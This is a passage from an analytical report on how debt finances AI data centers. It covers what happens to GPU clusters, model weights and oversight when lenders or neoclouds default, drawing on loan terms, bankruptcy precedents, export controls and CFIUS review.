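Officials have mostly given non-economic reasons for not pausing. Treasury Secretary Bessent cited China, although David Sacks cited economic growth. New Mexico's land commissioner rejected part of a project with $18 billion in loans, but this is weak evidence about what a national government would do, because the state would not have borne the banks' losses.

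A government that wanted to be able to order a pause could also reduce the damage in advance. The ECB wants policymakers to keep banks resilient and to deal with cash shortages and high borrowing at some non-bank firms, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). It proposed these measures to protect the financial system, but they would also make a pause less damaging. They would work best if governments acted before the debt grew much larger.

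### Or would credit slow AI by itself?

The opposite reading is that lenders will slow the buildout without help from regulators. Schmedders cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data center owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. If lenders believe this estimate, they will finance fewer projects.

A credit squeeze is unlikely to do much for people who want a slowdown for safety reasons. Lenders cut off the borrowers with the weakest credit, who may not be doing anything dangerous. Zankore, whose customers are mainly financial technology companies, couldn't complete its loan, while Meta, which trains its own frontier models, planned to spend 60% more. A squeeze also gives nobody the right to inspect a model, and it can end as soon as investors regain confidence.

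Both readings could be right, one after the other. Credit might slow construction for a year or two, until a large borrower nearly failed and a government rescued it.

The government's response to that first big failure would be the clearest evidence. If it lent money or gave guarantees to keep AI projects under construction, that would support the view that it is protecting the boom. The exposure argument would look much weaker if the government protected only banks and depositors and let other companies buy the data centers cheaply. Officials' stated reasons would also be evidence, for example if a finance ministry opposed a bill to pause AI, citing losses to pension funds.

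Researchers could study how far the damage spreads by comparing the prices of the Meta vehicles' bonds with those of similar vehicles that have other tenants, before and after S&P's announcement. If only the Meta bonds fell, the risk spreads through shared customers, and a government could order one company to stop without hurting the rest. If all the bonds fell, lenders were retreating from the whole sector. The same comparison on days when Congress advances a shutdown bill would show whether lenders fear oversight itself.

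To find out whether tight credit slows AI, researchers would have to track where the chips go. If Zankore's loan fails and a hyperscaler buys the GPUs instead, total compute hasn't changed. Comparing the power data centers draw in 2028 and 2029 with the plans announced before autumn 2026 would give a better answer than counting failed loans.

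## Who controls the hardware after a default?

After a default, the chips usually keep running under someone else's control, because a working cluster is worth far more than an idle one. Kulp (2026), in *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, quotes an expert who expects a failed neocloud's assets to survive, probably under a new owner and at a new price. If the old operator had voluntarily promised a government to report large training runs, the new one might not have to keep that promise.

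### From a missed payment to a sale

Suppose the customers behind CoreWeave's May 2026 loan stopped paying. The SPV keeps a reserve of three months' interest and one month's repayment, so it could pay at most one full monthly bill from it. It would default on the second unless CoreWeave, which guarantees the loan, put in its own money. American loans of this kind usually then go through these stages:

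| Stage | What the lenders can do | Who runs the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | Take control of the account that customers pay into | CoreWeave |
| Grace period, often a few business days for interest and none for principal | Wait, or negotiate new terms | CoreWeave |
| Acceleration | Demand the whole debt at once | CoreWeave |
| Action against the SPV's shares | Take over the SPV and choose its managers | CoreWeave, until the lenders replace it |
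| Action against the chips | Seize the servers, then sell them or rent them out | The buyer, or an operator that the lenders hire |
| Bankruptcy of the SPV | Very little without a judge's permission | Usually CoreWeave, under court supervision |

Lenders normally try to negotiate first. If that fails, their quickest option is to take the SPV's shares, which are part of their collateral. The servers would stay where they were and the SPV would keep its customer contracts. A registry of chip owners would show no change, although different people now controlled the SPV.

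Taking the chips themselves is more drastic. American commercial law lets a lender seize equipment or disable it in place without going to court, if the lender can do so peacefully. The lender must then sell or rent out the equipment on commercially reasonable terms. Ten days' notice to the borrower is generally enough.

Neither option is worth much if the customers leave. BCLP's *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026) advises lenders to get clear rights over the main contracts as well as the collateral, for example through direct agreements. In these, the customer typically promises to warn the lenders before ending its contract and to let them, or a company they choose, take the borrower's place.

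### What an SPV changes if its parent goes bankrupt

When an American company files for bankruptcy, its lenders must stop trying to seize its property. Its managers usually stay in charge while they reorganize the business, and with a judge's approval they can sell assets or end contracts. The process can take months or years.

Lawyers try to keep the chips out of the parent company's bankruptcy by making the special purpose vehicle (SPV) that owns them "bankruptcy-remote". The SPV has no other business, keeps its own accounts, and typically can't file for bankruptcy unless an independent director agrees. If CoreWeave failed, the SPV could in principle keep collecting money from customers and repaying its lenders.

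These protections have failed before. In 2009 the mall owner General Growth Properties put itself and more than 150 of its property-owning subsidiaries into bankruptcy, although many of them were still paying their lenders. It had replaced some of the subsidiaries' independent managers shortly beforehand. Several lenders objected, but the judge let the cases go ahead.

A parent's creditors could also ask a court to merge the SPV with the parent, arguing that the two were never separate in practice. If they won, the SPV's lenders would probably keep any valid claims on particular assets, because courts that merge companies have generally left such claims in place. Compute Law Blog warns that the lenders would instead become ordinary unsecured creditors, and reports that no court has yet ruled on this for an AI data center.

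The SPV also relies on CoreWeave to run its machines. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, it could ask the judge to let it drop the management contract. The lenders would keep their claim on the chips but would have to find another operator quickly.

When chips are leased, it may be unclear who owns them. xAI set up its deals with the Valor vehicle as sales and leasebacks. Fortune (2026) reports that the auditor, PwC, decided that xAI's subsidiary had kept effective control of the chips and treated the deals as loans, which put $9 billion of debt on SpaceX's balance sheet. A bankruptcy judge would face a similar question but would apply a legal test rather than an accounting one. In a true lease, a bankrupt tenant has to keep paying the rent or return the chips. If the lease is really a loan, the tenant may be able to keep the chips and repay the debt on new, court-approved terms.

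### Who can step in

The terms of four large deals differ in who takes charge after a default, and some are much better documented than others:

| Deal | Who can step in | What it can do | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's $5 billion loan, 2025 | The lenders | Take over the Colossus cluster and rent it out until the loan is paid off | Press reports |
| Anthropic's TPU racks | Broadcom | Take over Anthropic's lease or arrange a sale | Broadcom's June 2026 quarterly report |
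| Lake Mariner data center | Google | Pay the missed rent and take over Fluidstack's lease, or pay a termination fee | Epoch AI's account |
| OpenAI's Ohio campus | Nvidia | Take over the lease, or require a new tenant or a sale | The form of guarantee, which Nvidia filed |

The xAI lenders have the most direct right to take control of the hardware. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes xAI's Colossus as a cluster of 200,000 GPUs and points out that a default would put Apollo, one of the lenders, in the GPU rental business. McNulty relies on press reports rather than the loan agreement, and SpaceX has since bought xAI and borrowed much more, so the right may no longer apply.

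After a default in 2025, the lenders would have had to find a tenant. Anthropic now rents SpaceX's Tennessee data center, which has more than 220,000 GPUs, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX Recasts Itself as an AI‑Compute Provider With Major Google and Anthropic*. Google is renting about 110,000 more GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month at full capacity. A lender that took over a cluster with a tenant like these would have good reason to keep it running, although Anthropic can leave at short notice.

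Nvidia's rights in Ohio are the best documented, although the company removed some terms from the public copy. SB Energy, the landlord, must tell Nvidia about a default by OpenAI before it ends the lease, and Nvidia may fix the problem on OpenAI's behalf. If OpenAI becomes insolvent, or still hasn't paid and SB Energy intends to end the lease, Nvidia gets time to check the facts and can then choose one of five options:

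- take over the lease itself, or name another company as the tenant
- have SB Energy look for a new tenant
- have SB Energy put the property up for sale
- let the lease end
- put off the decision for up to a year while covering certain costs

SB Energy can't end the lease until Nvidia has chosen, and any lender with a claim on the property must agree not to interfere with Nvidia's rights. Nvidia could therefore have more say over the next user of the campus than its owner or the banks that financed it. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* reports that if the landlord looks for a tenant or a buyer, Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, which OpenAI has promised to pay back. That promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

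Nvidia can also enter the Ohio buildings to repossess, remove or sell equipment, but only equipment that it or an affiliate owns. If OpenAI buys its GPUs outright, Nvidia can't take them back under this clause. If another vehicle buys the GPUs and leases them to OpenAI, that vehicle and its lenders would decide what happens to the chips, even though Nvidia would decide what happens to the building.

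Anthropic's TPUs would raise the same difficulty, because Broadcom's rights concern the racks and Google's concern the buildings. Several companies would have to cooperate to keep the cluster running, and some have more than one interest in the outcome. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Apollo sponsors the vehicle, would take the vehicle's first losses and holds its senior debt.

### A cluster without its staff

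*A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1994) explains why a lender that seizes an asset may not get the asset's full value. The lender can take a machine but can't force the people who make it productive to stay.

Suppose a cluster will earn 100 if its present team keeps running it, but the lender could get only 40 for it without that team. If the owner owes 80, the owner can threaten to leave unless the lender reduces the debt. The lender would get only 40 by refusing, so it may have to accept any offer above that. A lender who foresees this will lend less and will want the debt to shrink as the equipment loses value, as it does in GPU loans.

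The threat is weaker if someone else can run the cluster. If another neocloud could earn 90 from it and charged 10 to run it, the lender would get 80 and have no reason to accept less than that. Many neoclouds use similar Nvidia systems, so lenders could probably replace the operator of an ordinary GPU cluster. Replacing the operator of a cluster as large and unusual as Colossus would be harder.

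McNulty describes what a new team would have to learn, such as which racks run hot in summer and which cooling loops are unreliable. Hardware also fails constantly. Meta's 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs included 148 GPU failures and 72 failures of the chips' memory, which gives an annual rate of

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

or about 50 failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Without repairs, the cluster would lose less than 1% of its chips in a month, so it could go on answering users for some time. A training run spread over thousands of chips is much more fragile, because one bad chip can crash the whole job or quietly corrupt the results. A seized cluster might therefore be able to do inference long before its new operator could train a frontier model on it.

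The lenders behind Colossus 2 have a claim on GPUs installed in xAI's own buildings. Longport notes that moving them would be expensive and that there may be no other takers. That may be one reason investors put in nearly 40% of the money as equity, compared with 10–20% in other recent data center deals.

Lenders can also try to control where the hardware goes. *SpaceX Lenders Horrified at Elon's Genius Idea to Blast Billions of Dollars* (Wilkins, 2026) reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that lenders in a $43 billion SpaceX deal tried to stop the company from sending the chips that served as collateral into orbit, where nobody could repossess them. Governments that want to track chips would welcome the same restriction.

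### What happened when bitcoin miners defaulted

No foreclosure on a large AI cluster or bankruptcy of a major neocloud had become public by early December 2026. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reported that investors were already worrying in October about which indebted neoclouds would survive. The closest precedents come from bitcoin miners, which also borrow against buildings full of specialized computers.

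In November 2022, two SPVs owned by the Bitcoin miner Iris Energy defaulted on about $108 million of loans. Their machines were earning around $2 million a month, while the loan payments were about $7 million a month. Iris switched those machines off and kept mining with machines the loans didn't cover. The lender, NYDIG, spent years in court trying to recover more from Iris, the parent company. Iris, now called IREN, has since become a neocloud with a large Microsoft contract.

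A smaller miner, NFN8, filed for bankruptcy in Texas on February 2, 2026, after a fire halved its capacity. It owed money to more than 250 companies and people who had leased it machines, and it borrowed $2.75 million to keep operating while seeking a buyer, according to Chapter11Cases' *Bitcoin Mining Company NFN8 Group Files Chapter 11 After Fire Cuts Capacity*. Payments to the machines' owners depended on where the machines were. Oladimeji's *Cryptominer NFN8 Files for Bankruptcy after Data Center Fire and Bitcoin Slump* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it kept paying for machines that still worked at certain sites. It suspended payments for stranded machines unless their owners objected.

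Bitcoin mining machines work independently, so they are easier to move and resell than GPUs that have to work together. Even so, the lenders and owners had trouble getting their money back, and in both cases the operator decided which machines stayed on.

### Model weights and customer data

A lender's claim covers the borrower's property. If a neocloud defaults, the lender may take the servers, but the model weights on them (the numbers that make up a trained model) still belong to the customer. The lender would have no right to use or sell the weights.

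Published contracts contain little guidance on protecting model weights during a handover. In the public copy, Nvidia's right to remove its equipment from the Ohio campus comes with no rule about erasing data first. Contracts between neoclouds and their customers probably cover deletion, but most are private.

Unplugging a server clears the GPU's own memory, and operators usually encrypt the storage drives, so a seized rack in a warehouse may reveal little. A takeover that leaves the hardware in place could be riskier, because the machines would stay on and the new managers might inherit the old operator's administrative access. Some recent GPUs can keep data encrypted while they work on it, which would reduce the risk.

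If the frontier developer itself went bankrupt, a judge could approve the sale of its weights, which would be among its most valuable assets. American law provides some protection for personal data in these sales. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the court appointed an official to review how a sale would affect customers' privacy. No equivalent official would have to check whether the buyer of a dangerous model could keep it secure.

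### Who could buy seized chips

A single foreclosure could change who controls a large amount of compute. CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan covers 71.42% of the equipment's cost, so if fully drawn it would support about $4.3 billion in purchases. At the example campus's price of $56,000 per GPU, that would buy more than 75,000 GPUs, about three-quarters of the campus's total.

A lender can sell these chips to another American company without an export license. A lender in a hurry may sell them in small lots to resellers, who are harder for officials to track. Sending the chips to a Chinese company would still require a license, even if a court had approved the sale. Lenders to a project like Zankore's in Indonesia would also need a license to move the chips to some neighboring countries, so they would have fewer buyers and probably get a lower price.

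A foreign takeover of an American operator could face review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that can refer such deals to the president, who can block them. A foreign bank's loan doesn't normally count as a takeover, but CFIUS will consider a case once a default makes it likely that the bank will gain control. It takes into account whether the bank has arranged for Americans to run the business.

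CFIUS has reviewed a bankruptcy sale like this before. A123 Systems, a battery maker with federal funding, went bankrupt in 2012, and the Chinese company Wanxiang won the auction. CFIUS approved the purchase in January 2013, but A123's military business went to an American buyer.

CFIUS review and export rules leave some gaps. CFIUS reviews the purchase of businesses, so a sale of used servers alone may fall outside its powers. Export rules cover chips that someone ships or transfers, so they apply less clearly when a foreign buyer acquires the shares of an SPV whose chips stay where they are. CFIUS reviews can also take three months or more, while a lender has to give only ten days' notice before a sale. The government can order a buyer to undo a takeover later, but by then the chips may have left the country.

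Bankruptcy would give officials more time. Court filings are mostly public, the judge has to approve any large sale, and government agencies can object. The freeze on creditors also doesn't stop regulators from enforcing their own rules. Officials would have the least warning if private lenders quietly took over an SPV's shares.

### How control could gather in a few companies

A wave of defaults would also increase the influence of the companies that guarantee the debt. If many neoclouds lost their other customers, Nvidia would have to pay for the capacity under its AI cloud agreements, which SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) describes as take-or-pay. Nvidia's August filing lists $36 billion of these agreements, enough to rent about 340,000 GPUs for six years at $2 per GPU-hour. Nvidia would decide who used the chips, although the neoclouds would still run them.

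The Ohio campus is larger still. Nvidia says OpenAI's existing and planned purchases of its hardware total about 12 gigawatts, and the first phase in Ohio accounts for about a third of that. Nvidia's right to choose the next tenant would therefore affect much more than one building. Google could similarly end up with data centers built for Anthropic, which competes with Google's own models.

If a few large American companies took over failed projects, some kinds of oversight would be easier. A government would need to reach only those companies instead of dozens of SPVs and neoclouds, and they already have staff who handle export rules. But the companies would also have more power over which AI developers could continue, and a government that relied on them to rescue failed projects might be reluctant to set strict conditions.

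If Nvidia had to replace OpenAI as the tenant in Ohio, few companies could take on the site's 4.25 gigawatts, and most of those that could are hyperscalers or frontier developers. Splitting the site among smaller tenants would spread control more widely, but officials would then have to keep track of several users across its nine data centers.
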